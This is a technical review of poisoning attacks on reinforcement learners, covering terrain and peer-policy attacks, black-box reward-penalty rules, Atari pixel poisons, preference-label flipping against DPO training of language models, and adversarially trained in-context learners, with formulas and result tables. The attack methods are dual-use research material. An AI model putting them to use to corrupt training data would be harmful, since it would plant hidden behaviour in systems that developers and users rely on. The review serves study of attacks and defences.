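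Their main test uses a small grid in which every cell has a height. A move's chance of success depends on the height difference between the two cells, and the learner gets a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches the goal. The attacker raises and lowers cells to make the learner take a particular path. This changes the transition probabilities, not the rewards, so it is not reward poisoning.

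The attacker's problem is still an MDP much like the one in the 2020 work, but the attacker acts less often. It adjusts the heights, lets the learner train in the new terrain for a fixed number of steps, then observes the resulting policy and adjusts the heights again. The attacker's state is the learner's current policy and the changes made so far. Xu and colleagues train the attacker with TD3 when it can change heights continuously and with DQN when it chooses from a fixed set of changes.

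The attacker wants the learner to follow the target policy and also wants to change the terrain as little as possible. Xu and colleagues combine the two aims by comparing what is happening now, the current policy in the altered terrain, with the attacker's ideal, the target policy in the original terrain. They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the probability of the next state and action is a product of two factors, the cost for a given state and action splits into a sum:

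$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T_u \,\|\, T_0) + \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_u}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi^\dagger(\cdot\mid s'))\big].$$

The first term measures how far the altered transition probabilities $T_u$ are from the original $T_0$, and the second measures how far the learner's policy $\pi$ is from the target policy $\pi^\dagger$. The total cost averages this sum over the states and actions that the learner visits. The formula has no parameter for giving one term more weight than the other.

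After training, the learner took the target action in 95% of the target states. Xu and colleagues also ran the 2020 reward-poisoning attackers on the same task. TD3 combined with FAA reached 85%, and plain TD3 reached 40%. The 40% result is independent evidence that plain TD3 fails to teach the target action in many target states.

The comparison between changing terrain and changing rewards is less informative. The two kinds of change have no common unit, and Xu and colleagues don't state the bound $\Delta$ for the reward attackers. Their learners also used a learning rate of 0.1, which requires FAA to make corrections nine times as large as at the rate of 0.9 in the original experiments. A bound that was too small could explain why FAA fell short of 100%. Xu and colleagues also describe FAA as holding the learner's Q-values fixed once a target state has the right action, and object that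 this requires control over the learner. But in Zhang and colleagues' design, the attacker protects finished states only by altering rewards.

Some changes to the terrain were also large. In a test with two goals, the attacker led the learner to the goal it wouldn't otherwise have chosen, and some transition probabilities shifted by 0.793.

### A planning horizon that follows the learner

*Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks* (Bector, Aradhya and colleagues, 2024) used the same terrain attack with a harder target. According to the paper, the target path in the earlier grid tests was good by the learner's own standard, and only the terrain kept the learner from taking it. The new target, on a 4 × 4 grid, was a path three times as long as the shortest one.

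Their attacker knows the terrain exactly but can't look inside the learner, which uses Q-learning. The attacker records the last action the learner took in each cell, and a separate network compresses this record into five numbers. The attacker's only inputs are these five numbers and the 16 terrain heights. It can change the terrain up to 15 times per attack, and the learner trains for 80 episodes between changes.

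A discount factor of 0.80 gives the attacker a planning horizon of about 5 steps. At 0.99 the horizon is about 100 steps, so the attacker weights all the steps of a 15-step attack almost equally. Bector and colleagues see problems with any fixed value. With a long horizon, the attacker relies on predicting what a partly hidden and constantly changing learner will do many steps later. In their tests, the attacker's accuracy varied more during training as the discount factor rose. With a short horizon, the attacker found strategies that worked in training but carried over poorly to new learners. Of the five values they tried, 0.90 was the best compromise, but finding it took a separate training run for each value, and the best value could change if the learner's task or environment changed.

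Their algorithm, γDDPG, recalculates the discount after every change to the terrain. It measures the distance between the current situation and the attacker's ideal, much as Xu and colleagues do, and scales this distance to a number between 0.80 and 0.99. The critic then learns towards

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma_t\,Q'(x_t,\mu'(x_t)),$$

which is the usual DDPG formula except that each stored transition carries its own discount $\gamma_t$. Here $x_t$ is the attacker's new state. When the learner is far from the target or the terrain has changed a lot, the distance is large, and the attacker looks far ahead for a way out. When the learner is nearly where the attacker wants it and the terrain is close to the original, the attacker concentrates on the next few steps.

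The reward $r_t$ now measures only how close the learner's behaviour is to the target, and the cost of changing the terrain affects the attacker only through the discount. Bector and colleagues intend this to put accuracy first while limiting the effort, which the single combined cost couldn't do.

A discount that depends on the situation also changes which situations are worth reaching, and the direction of this effect depends on the sign of the reward. Suppose an attack lasts 15 steps. If the attacker scores 1 per step and the discount is 0.80, its discounted total is 4.8. If it scores only 0.5 per step but the discount is 0.99, the total is 7.0, so the attacker would do better by staying away from its target. If the reward is a penalty for the remaining distance to the target, the effect reverses and the attacker has good reason to move closer. Bector and colleagues describe the reward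 only as a measure of closeness, so it is unclear which case applies.

They tried several ways of measuring the distance. The best was the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a near miss counts as better than a distant one. They tested each trained attacker on 20 learners, half of them with random seeds not used in the attacker's training. In all 20 attacks, the attacker with this discount had higher average accuracy and changed the terrain less than every other attacker, including the one with a fixed discount of 0.90 and the 2021 terrain attacker. Under the fixed-discount attacker, learners ended up taking the target action in about 65% of the target states.

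The 20 attacks all used the single best strategy from training, so they show that one trained attacker beat other trained attackers, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if all the attackers were trained again. During training, the fixed discount of 0.90 gave better accuracy than the Wasserstein discount, whose advantage appeared only in the final tests. Bector and colleagues also tuned the adaptive method, choosing the range from 0.80 to 0.99 after trying five ranges.

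The comparison with the 2021 attacker is weaker still. That attacker took so long to train that it was run only once, compared with four times for γDDPG, and it got stuck on a poor strategy for the rest of its roughly 20,000 practice attacks. Besides using a fixed discount of 0.95, it differed from γDDPG in its reward and in how it learned to summarise the learner's behaviour, so the adaptive discount may not account for all of the gap between them.

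There is also some evidence against the proposed mechanism. If short horizons kept the effort down, small fixed discounts should have led to smaller changes in the terrain, but in the tests they led to slightly larger ones.

These attackers can't see inside the learner, but they still need a lot of practice attacking one. 20,000 practice attacks, with 15 changes per attack and 80 learner episodes per change, would take up to 24 million learner episodes, which is practical only in simulation.

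### Steering a learner through its peer

An attacker who cannot change the rewards or the dynamics directly may still control another agent that the learner interacts with. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. The attacker changes the policy of the learner's peer, which in effect changes the learner's environment, because the learner's rewards and transitions depend on what both agents do. The attacker aims to make the target policy the learner's best response by some margin, while keeping the peer as close as possible to its normal behaviour.

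The attacker chooses the peer's policy in advance and doesn't adjust it as the learner progresses. The attacker doesn't need to see the learner's parameters or know its algorithm, as long as the learner ends up with a nearly best response to the peer.

Controlling a peer gives an attacker much less influence over the learner than controlling the reward. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, the peer chooses between actions $a$ and $b$. The learner earns 1 for making the same choice, 0 for a different one, and a fixed amount $r$ below 1 for sitting out. Normally both play $a$. An attacker that wants the learner to sit out can make the peer unpredictable, but one of the two actions will still match the peer's at least half the time and so earn at least 0.5 on average. The attack can therefore work only if $r$ is at least 0.5 plus the margin by which sitting out must beat the other choices.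 An attacker with access to the reward could raise $r$ above 1.

If reward changes have no size limit, a reward attacker can always install any target policy. For attacks through a peer, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-hard. They show that any efficient method for deciding this could also solve 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known efficient general method. The problem is hard because the peer's policy affects both the learner's reward in a state and how often the learner reaches that state, so the conditions for success contain products of unknowns. The result concerns the worst case, and many practical cases may be easy, but it does mean that a failed search is poor evidence that no attack exists.

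They propose two ways to search. One works on a table of the peer's action probabilities and requires a model of the environment. It improves the policy in cautious steps, reducing the amount by which the target policy falls short of being the best response while keeping the cost of the attack low. The other needs no model and trains neural networks for both agents:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; \mathcal L(\theta) + \lambda\big[\rho(\pi_\theta,\pi_\phi)-\rho(\pi_\theta,\pi^\dagger)\big].$$

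$\pi_\theta$ is the peer's policy, $\mathcal L(\theta)$ measures how far it departs from normal, and the return $\rho$ is what the learner earns. The network $\pi_\phi$ represents the learner and searches for the most profitable reply to the peer, so the bracket is the amount the learner could gain by abandoning the target policy. The attacker trains the peer to make this gain small while keeping its behavior close to normal. Because the formula trades off these aims, a solution may leave the learner some reason to deviate. The tabular search checks the actual condition, but may fail to find a solution even if one exists.

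### Does an attack work on another learner?

Training on a substitute learner helps an attacker only if the attack also works on learners it didn't train against. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained one terrain attacker on each of Q-learning, Sarsa (which updates towards the value of the action the learner actually takes next) and Monte Carlo learning (which waits for the end of an episode and uses the total reward), then ran each attacker against the other two algorithms. Every attacker installed the target action in more than 80% of the target states within 3,000 steps. Attackers that faced the algorithm they had trained on reached about 100% within 2,000 steps.

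In these tests the attacker could still see the learner's policy. Xu and colleagues then also removed that access, so the attacker had to infer the policy from the learner's recent moves. An attacker trained on Q-learning was eventually as successful against Sarsa and Monte Carlo learners as it was with full access, but it took longer. This attacker still knew the terrain. A follow-up paper, *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022), addresses attacks where both the environment and the learner are unknown.

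Q-learning was the best stand-in and Monte Carlo was clearly the worst. Xu and colleagues suggest that a stand-in should explore a lot, so that the attacker meets more varied behaviour. That's plausible, but exploration may not explain the result, because they list the same exploration rate of 0.1 for all three algorithms.

Xu and colleagues' explanation for why the attack transfers at all is more convincing. The environment determines which policy is best, and the algorithm mostly affects how quickly the learner finds it. If the attacker reshapes the terrain until the target path is the best one, any competent learner should end up on it. By the same logic, a fixed false reward function should also work on many learners. But two learners with different discount factors can have different best policies in the same terrain. All three learners in the study used a discount factor of 1 and worked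 with tables on small grids.

Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, made poisons for a particular neural network. They slightly changed the pixels that agents learning Atari games saw during training. They wanted an agent to play normally except in one chosen situation, where it should take a particular wrong action. They calculated the pixel changes, rather than training an attacker to find them, so that the learner's ordinary update would push its weights in the direction the attacker wanted. This requires access to those weights.

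With that access, the attack worked well. In the game Seaquest, the attackers altered a quarter of the training data by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, and the agents chose the action they wanted with a probability between 66% and 93%, depending on the action. In Breakout, which has only four actions, changes of at most 1 were enough for the attack to work.

Foley and colleagues then used poisons calculated on one Breakout agent to train a separate one. They poisoned all of the training data, again by up to 8, and tried to induce each of the four actions in turn. Each time, the agent chose the wanted action with a probability of 0% and one of the others with a probability of 100%. Clean agents in this situation choose all four actions about equally often. If the poison had no directed effect and the agent settled on an action at random, it would miss the wanted one in all four attempts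 about 32% of the time. So there is no sign that the attack transferred, but four attempts can't rule out a weak effect.

Sun and colleagues had more success with poisons computed from gradients. When their attacker couldn't see the learner's policy, it trained an imitation of that policy alongside it, using the same data and the same algorithm, which the attacker knew. The attack still reduced the learner's reward, though less than with full access. This was probably easier than Foley and colleagues' test because the attacker could train its imitation on the learner's own experience with the right algorithm, and because it only had to lower performance, not make the learner take one particular action in one situation.

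None of these experiments tests whether a trained attacker that alters rewards works on a different learner. The question doesn't arise for most of the later black-box reward attacks, because they don't use a trained attacker. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive TD3 attacker could be tried on a Sarsa learner, which also keeps a Q-table, but a policy-gradient learner has no such table for the attacker to read.

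## Black-box attacks designed without a trained attacker, 2022 to 2026

An attacker can also poison a learner without studying it. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois began attacking deep-RL learners with fixed rules, such as subtracting 25 from the reward whenever the learner takes a certain action in a certain state. These rules need no training and almost no computing power, and an attacker can use the same rule on very different learners. But they give the attacker little control over which states the learner visits.

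### Training the learner in a false environment

Xu, Zeng and Singh assume an attacker that sees each state, action and reward as it occurs. The attacker doesn't know the learner's algorithm, the transition probabilities or the reward function, and it can't store past observations and learn from them. It therefore can't predict how a particular learner will respond to a particular perturbation, but it can predict that almost any good learner in an unchanging environment will find a near-optimal policy and then mostly follow it.

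The attacker therefore chooses a false reward function $\hat R$ and keeps it fixed. Each perturbation is the false reward minus the true one, so the learner effectively trains in a different MDP with the same states, actions and transitions. Xu, Zeng and Singh call this an adversarial MDP attack. Like the attack that Zhang and colleagues built from $Q'$, it is non-adaptive, but here the attacker must choose $\hat R$ without knowing the environment and must alter few rewards.

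It can keep the number of altered rewards low by changing only the rewards for actions that are not the best ones in the false environment. Suppose that, in any fixed environment, the learner departs from the best action on at most a share $q$ of its $T$ steps, except with a small probability $p$ that it fails to learn. With a discrete set of actions, the attacker then alters at most

$$(1-p)\,qT + pT$$

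rewards on average. With $q = 0.05$ and $p = 0.01$, that is about 6% of all steps, and most of them come early, before the learner has settled on the false optimum.

### Three simple rules

The *uniform random* attack is a baseline that adds a constant to the reward with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the state and action. On average it changes every reward by the same amount, so it affects which policy is best only if some policies lead to longer episodes than others, as they do in CartPole. Zhang and colleagues' comparison attack on CartPole was the same rule with probability 1, adding −1.1 to the reward at every step. With the perturbation of 5 that Xu, Zeng and Singh allowed on CartPole, a uniform random attack would have to alter more than a fifth of all rewards to push the average reward from 1 to below zero.

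In the *action evasion* (AE) attack, the attacker generates a random policy before training starts and subtracts $\Delta$ from the reward whenever the learner takes the action that this policy prescribes. The learner learns to avoid one arbitrary action in every state. In a maze with many junctions, the avoided action is likely to be the only way to the exit at one or more junctions, but in an open room the learner can take a slightly longer route and lose little reward.

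The *action inducing* (AI) attack works better in the open room. It also starts from a random policy, but it subtracts $\Delta$ from the reward whenever the learner takes an action other than the one that policy picks. The learner ends up following the random policy, which usually performs poorly.

With only two actions, AE and AI are equivalent, because punishing "left" is the same as inducing "right". With four actions, a learner that starts by choosing at random triggers the AE penalty on a quarter of its steps and the AI penalty on three quarters, so AI uses up a limited budget faster. For continuous actions, both attacks count an action as matching the random policy if it lies within a chosen radius of that policy's action.

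### Large damage from few changes

Xu, Zeng and Singh tested the attacks on eight simulated tasks. The learners under attack were two variants of DQN on four tasks with discrete actions, including CartPole and MountainCar, and DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on four robot control tasks. The attacks had limits on the share of steps altered, the size of each perturbation and the total perturbation per episode. Damage was measured by the best performance the learner reached at any point in training, which is a strict test because an attack does badly if the learner finds even one good policy.

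Training on Hopper, a one-legged robot, lasted 600,000 steps. Each perturbation had a size of 25, with a limit of 2,500 per episode. The table gives the average best return over ten runs. Without an attack, TD3 reached 3,502 and SAC 3,496.

| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps altered | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, uniform random | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, AE | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
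| TD3, AI | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |
| SAC, uniform random | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, AE | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, AI | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |

AE ruined the TD3 learner by altering at most 1% of rewards (6,000). Against SAC at the same limit, results varied so much between runs that the attack probably ruined some learners and barely affected others. AI did worse with a 2% budget than with a 1% budget against both learners. This may be chance, since each attack depends on a randomly generated policy.

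Which attack works better depends on the task and the learner, so an attacker that knows nothing about the environment can't tell in advance which one to use. AE did far more damage to DDPG on HalfCheetah, while AI did more to a DQN variant on MountainCar. The attacks failed in a few cases, for example against the same DQN variant on LunarLander.

Xu, Zeng and Singh also tried flipping the sign of every reward until the budget ran out. With a 1% limit, this did about as little damage as the uniform random attack, and the TD3 learner on Hopper still reached 3,157. Flipping every reward creates a false environment that is very harmful in principle, because the worst policy becomes the best, but it requires the attacker to alter every step.

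The successful attacks alter few rewards, but by large amounts. On Hopper, the best and worst policies differ by about 4 in average reward per step, so a perturbation of 25 is roughly six times that range. Across the eight tasks, this ratio was between 3 and 7. On MountainCar, every true reward is −1, and a poisoned one is −3.5. Anyone who looked at the rewards would notice the change, and clipping rewards to their normal range would remove the attack on MountainCar.

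### Installing a chosen policy

AE and AI only make a learner perform badly, but *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) extended the approach to push the learner toward a target policy $\pi^\dagger$. The distance $d(a,\pi^\dagger(s))$ between an action $a$ and the target action ranges from 0 to 1. For discrete actions it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and for continuous actions it is the ordinary distance divided by the largest possible distance. The attacker wants this distance to be small on average over the whole of training.

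They set three conditions for an efficient attack:

- The learner must be able to learn in the false environment, in the sense that its actions there are on average within a small distance $q$ of the best ones, except with a small probability $p$.
- The target policy must be the best policy in the false environment.
- The perturbation for an action must be at most $\Delta \cdot d(a,\pi^\dagger(s))$, so that the attacker leaves the target action alone and changes the rewards for similar actions only slightly.

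The first two conditions keep the average distance to the target below $q+p$. The third limits the total perturbation to $\Delta$ times the sum of the distances, and so to at most $(q+p)\,T\Delta$.

Xu and Singh then choose the attack that uses the third condition to the full:

$$\delta_t = -\Delta \cdot d(a_t,\pi^\dagger(s_t)).$$

Despite its name, the adaptive target attack is non-adaptive in the sense used here, because the perturbation depends only on the current state and action. Only the size of the penalty adapts, growing with the action's distance from the target action. The attacker can calculate the penalty without knowing the true rewards.

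Under the three conditions, no other attack with the same $\Delta$ gives the target policy a larger lead over its closest rival. The target policy's own value never changes, because the attacker doesn't alter the rewards for target actions. A rival policy can lose at most $\Delta$ times its distance from the target at each step, and this attack always causes that maximum loss. So if any attack of this kind can make the target policy the best one, this attack can too.

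The third condition makes the attacker use larger perturbations, however, because it doesn't let the attacker reward target actions. On the five-cell chain, bumping into the wall forever is worth −1 without a bonus, and walking to the goal is worth 0.385 minus a single penalty for stepping right out of the leftmost cell. The attack therefore needs a $\Delta$ above 1.385, about 13 times the 0.103 that is enough for an attacker that may also reward the bumps. But it doesn't have to change any rewards while the learner follows the target policy, whereas the other attacker has to keep rewarding every bump. Xu, Zeng and Singh describe the same trade-off for AI, where an attacker could use smaller perturbations if it also rewarded target actions, but would have to alter many more steps.

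### Results on MountainCar and HalfCheetah

Xu and Singh attacked a DQN variant trained for 240,000 steps on MountainCar and a TD3 learner trained for 600,000 steps on HalfCheetah. The target policies were random, medium-quality or expert. On both tasks, the learners' actions came close to the target policy's when $\Delta$ was large enough. When it was too small, their actions sometimes stayed about as far from the target's as they were without an attack, probably because the target was no longer the best policy in the false environment.

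They also tested the attack with a cap on the total perturbation, using a $\Delta$ of 3 on MountainCar and 50 on HalfCheetah. The learner mostly took actions close to the target even after the attacker had run out of budget, unless the cap was very low. By then the learner rarely tried other actions, so it was slow to discover that their true rewards were higher.

Two simpler attacks did worse under the same cap. One added $\Delta$ for target actions and subtracted it for all others. Because it altered the reward at every step, it used up its budget early, and the clean rewards that followed reversed its effect. The other, for continuous actions, subtracted a constant whenever the learner's action was outside a fixed radius around the target. If the radius is large, the learner gains nothing by moving closer to the target once inside, but if it is small, the learner may never find the unpunished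 region, because all actions outside it receive the same penalty. A penalty that shrinks steadily as the action gets closer to the target avoids both problems.

Results on other tasks were more mixed. The table gives the average distance to the target with and without the attack, and the average perturbation per step.

| Task, learner and target | Distance without attack | Distance with attack | Perturbation per step |
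|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, DQN variant, random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, DQN variant, expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, DQN variant, expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, DDPG, random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Walker2d, SAC, expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

On Walker2d the learner kept departing from the target, so the attacker had to keep perturbing the rewards. The perturbations were large, averaging 9.0 per step, nearly twice the reward per step that a very good policy gets on that task.

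The expert target policies were harder to install than the random ones, even though the original reward already favors expert behavior. Perhaps the random policies varied less from state to state and so were easier to copy.

The journal version, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025), calls the attack universally efficient against any efficient learning algorithm. This claim assumes that the learner does well in the false environment. The 2023 preprint assumes that suitable values of $q$ and $p$ always exist, which is trivially true if they can be large. The guarantee is useful only when they are small, which the theorem doesn't establish. The experiments show that they are small for Acrobot, but much less clearly for Walker2d.

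### The case against costlier attackers

Xu, Zeng and Singh argue that earlier attackers need too much knowledge and computation to be practical. They raise four specific objections to the attack by Sun and colleagues, which recalculates its perturbations for every batch. Only some of these objections also apply to the TD3 attacker of 2020.

| Objection | Sun and colleagues | TD3 attacker |
|---|---|---|
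| It must know the learner's update rule | Yes | Yes, and it also needs the learner's internal state and a model of the environment |
| It must see a whole training batch before it acts | Yes | No, it acts at every step |
| It works only on learners that train solely on data from their current policy | Yes | No, it attacked Q-learning and DQN |
| It needs more computation than the learner | Yes, during the attack | Yes, but mostly before the attack |

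The knowledge objection applies even more strongly to the TD3 attacker. The computation objection applies to its five million training steps but hardly to the attack itself. Xu, Zeng and Singh name both Zhang and colleagues and *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* when they make this objection. The latter's attack, U2, works on a sequence of learners and observes only their actions. U2 provably performs nearly as well as a white-box attack, so an attacker doesn't need inside knowledge if it can learn from one victim after another.

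They also argue that attacks designed for tabular learners become impossible to solve when states are continuous. This is true of FAA, but the TD3 attacker worked against a DQN learner on CartPole. Xu, Zeng and Singh overlook that experiment when they call Sun and colleagues' paper the only other work on reward poisoning in deep RL.

To compare AE directly with Sun and colleagues' attack, they ran it in that attack's original code and under the same limits, against a PPO learner on the robot task Swimmer. The version of Sun and colleagues' attack they used was given the learning algorithm but not the network's weights. The learner's average return over training was 30.1 without an attack, 25.5 under Sun and colleagues' attack and 14.8 under AE. Computing the attack took 7,050 seconds for Sun and colleagues' method and 136 for AE. In a similar test with a target policy, Xu and Singh found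 their attack about as effective as Sun and colleagues' and about 50 times faster.

These results favour the fixed rules, but they cover only one task and one learner. The target policy in the second test was also very simple, taking the same action in every state. The attackers could poison every batch in that test, and apparently in the first as well. Sun and colleagues designed their attack largely to choose which batches to poison, so the comparison does not test one of the attack's main strengths.

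A fixed rule can also require training an agent beforehand. The targeted attack needs a complete target policy, which prescribes an action in any state the learner might reach. Xu and Singh obtained their medium and expert targets by training agents in the same environment. An attacker that did this would need access to the environment and about as much computation as the learner. Only random targets, or simple ones written by hand, avoid this requirement. A stronger version of AE, which lowered the return on Swimmer to −2.2, has the same requirement because it steers the learner away from an expert's actions.

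### What a fixed rule cannot do

The best argument for adaptive attacks is that they can change which actions they encourage over time. On the five-cell chain, FAA first encourages steps to the left and later discourages them. A non-adaptive attack can't do this because its rule is fixed. It can make some states more attractive than others, but it can't lead the learner to a state by a route that the target policy forbids.

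With a $\Delta$ of 1.5, Xu and Singh's attack would make the target policy the best one on the five-cell chain. But it would keep the learner walking right in the other cells, so the attacker would again wait about 8,000 steps for a chance visit to the leftmost cell.

Xu and Singh's measure of success would barely reflect this failure. While the attacker waits, the learner takes the target action on about 95% of steps, deviating only when it explores at random. Its average distance to the target is therefore about 0.05, the same as for a learner that has adopted the target policy everywhere. Under the attack cost $J$, however, all of those steps are failures.

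However, the evidence for this advantage of adaptive attacks comes only from learners with small tables. It is an open question whether an adaptive attacker could lead a deep-RL learner to rarely visited states.

Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches at equal budget. Neither Illinois paper tests FAA or the TD3 attacker. The closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on the chain, but it did not limit the number of altered steps or the total perturbation, both of which the fixed rules are designed to keep low. A fair test would limit both, along with the perturbation at each step, and the trained attacker would then need its remaining budget in its state.

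### Poisoned preferences in language-model training

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and an attacker can poison this data by flipping the labels that record which answer was preferred. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study this attack on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the labels without a separate reward model. For a simple class of models, they show that flipping a given label shifts the gradient of the training loss by the same vector whatever the model's current parameters. The attacker therefore looks for the smallest set of flips whose vectors add up to the shift that makes the target policy optimal. This problem is NP-hard in general, so they use an approximate lattice method for small data sets and a faster greedy method that picks one label at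 a time. In a test with 50 real comparisons, both methods recovered the exact seven flips used to construct the target. The test used a simple model on top of a frozen text encoder, not a model that generates text, and the attacker had to know the encoder's features. Two earlier attacks also work without a trained attacker. *RLHFPoison* (2023) uses a fixed ranking rule to select which labels to flip so that the model's answers become longer, and *Best-of-Venom* (2024) injects new preference pairs. There seems to be no published attack on preference data that trains its attacker by reinforcement learning. There is also less reason to train one when the data set is fixed, because the attacker can choose all its changes at once. Some newer training methods have no preference labels to poison. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO, a reinforcement-learning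 method, can score answers with fixed rules instead, although untrusted computers that generate the answers could still poison the training.

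## Training attacker and learner against each other

A trained attacker can also help the defence by giving a learner practice with poisoned rewards. This practice helps only if the way of learning is itself learned, as with in-context reinforcement learning. An ordinary Q-learner doesn't benefit because its update rule is fixed, so it will treat suspicious rewards in the next run exactly as it did in the last.

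### Learning without changing weights

An in-context learner is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, that developers have already trained on many tasks. On a new task its weights stay fixed, but it takes its own history of states, actions and rewards as input, and its choices improve as that history grows. An attacker can therefore still poison it after training, which is impossible with an ordinary frozen policy.

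Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one such learner, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). Each training example consists of a history $D$ from a randomly drawn task, a state $s$ from the same task, and the best action $a^*$ in that state. The transformer $M_\theta$ learns to predict the action by minimising

$$-\log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D)$$

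for histories of every length. On a new task it starts with an empty history, draws an action from its own predictions, adds the result to the history and repeats.

DPT explores without being trained to. A short history fits many tasks, so DPT spreads its predictions over the actions that would be best in each. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes this as three implicit steps: the transformer infers from the history which tasks are likely, draws one, and acts optimally for it. This is called posterior sampling, and Lee and colleagues prove that DPT is equivalent to it under certain conditions. But DPT treats the rewards in its history as accurate, so false rewards lead it to infer the wrong task.

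### A separate attacker for every task

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, add a second phase of training and call the result AT-DPT, for "adversarially trained". They draw 200 tasks and give each its own attacker. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The transformer plays one episode of every task. At each step, with a fixed probability, it sees the attacker's reward instead of the true one.
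2. Each attacker adjusts its perturbations to lower the true reward that the transformer collects.
3. The transformer trains to predict the best action from the poisoned history.

The main tests use bandits, tasks with a single state in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several "arms". Here there are five, with average rewards drawn between 0 and 1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The plain attacker consists of little more than five numbers. It is non-adaptive and simply adds $\phi(i)$ to the reward for arm $i$. Leaving out a similar penalty on the randomness of the perturbations, it maximises

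$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right] - \lambda \max\big(0,\ \lVert\phi\rVert_2 - B\big),$$

where $r_h$ is the true reward at step $h$ and $H$ is 500. The budget $B$ is 3 and $\lambda$ is 10. The budget is soft, since an attacker may exceed it by 1 if that costs the learner more than 10 in reward.

The attackers learn by REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that samples random variations of the perturbations and moves towards those followed by low true reward. A bandit has no distant states, so the poor exploration that limited plain TD3 on the chain isn't a problem here.

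### Results on bandits

The table shows regret over 500 steps with 40% of rewards poisoned, where lower is better for the learner. Picking arms at random would give a regret of about 167. Thompson sampling is posterior sampling with a prior chosen by hand, and UCB picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The "robust" versions are designed to withstand corrupted rewards, and Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned or modified them to work better. All intervals are 95% over ten runs.

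| Learner | Attackers trained against this learner | Attackers trained against AT-DPT | Random perturbations | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 ± 1.2 | 24.2 ± 1.2 | 38.7 ± 1.7 | 13.0 ± 0.9 |
| DPT | 59.4 ± 5.2 | 63.6 ± 8.6 | 37.2 ± 1.2 | 11.5 ± 0.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 ± 3.8 | 106.3 ± 3.8 | 34.2 ± 1.6 | 8.7 ± 0.6 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 ± 5.0 | 102.9 ± 4.5 | 33.9 ± 1.6 | 10.2 ± 0.4 |
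| UCB | 88.1 ± 3.4 | 104.1 ± 3.6 | 38.1 ± 2.2 | 16.0 ± 0.5 |
| Robust UCB | 82.5 ± 5.1 | 86.0 ± 4.4 | 31.8 ± 1.6 | 15.8 ± 0.5 |

AT-DPT performs much better than the other learners, and an example shows the probable reason. Suppose the best arm has an average reward of 0.8 and the attacker subtracts 3 from 40% of its rewards. The average observed reward is then $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times (-2.2) = -0.4$, which is lower than the true average of any arm, so a learner that relies on averages stops choosing the best arm.

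Robust UCB discards the lowest 40% and the highest 40% of each arm's rewards before averaging. This removes the poison but leaves only the lowest third of the clean rewards, whose average is about 0.47, which is 0.33 too low. An error of that size can change the ranking of the arms, because the best arm leads the second best by only 0.17 on average. With 10% of rewards poisoned, the error by the same calculation is only about 0.06, and robust UCB comes much closer to AT-DPT (18.9 ± 1.3 for robust UCB and 14.1 ± 0.7 for AT-DPT, in a test with longer-trained attackers).

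AT-DPT trained on hundreds of these bandits, so it can learn that a reward of −2.2 is practically impossible without an attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues similarly attribute its performance to having learned which tasks are plausible and how to correct its inferences for the attacker's interference. DPT trained on the same kind of bandits, so it has also learned which tasks are plausible, but not how to correct for an attacker. Against trained attackers, its regret lies between AT-DPT's and that of the hand-designed algorithms. Those algorithms had no training, so the comparison with them shows the benefit of training on similar tasks more than a flaw in their design.

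This training also depends on knowing the best action in every training task. When a random 30% of the best-action labels were replaced with the second-best arm, AT-DPT's regret against attackers trained to target it rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

### How good were the attackers?

AT-DPT's regret was 38.7 under random perturbations and 24.2 under attackers trained against it with the same budget. A well-trained attacker should do at least as much damage as random perturbations, so these attackers were far from the worst AT-DPT could face.

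Part of the reason is that AT-DPT was tested on attackers that had trained against a different copy of it. Sasnauskas and colleagues took these attackers from runs with another random seed, so that AT-DPT would not face attackers it had already seen in training. The attackers in the Thompson sampling row, by contrast, had trained against exactly the algorithm they were tested on. Training attackers from scratch against the finished AT-DPT, with its weights frozen, would be a harder test.

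AT-DPT may also have learned to use the attack as a clue to which arm is best. An attacker that always lowers the best arm's rewards gives that arm away, while random perturbations carry no such information. Results on linear bandits, where an arm's reward depends on known features, support this. Poisoning 20% of rewards lowered AT-DPT's regret from 3.89 ± 0.86 to 1.37 ± 0.94.

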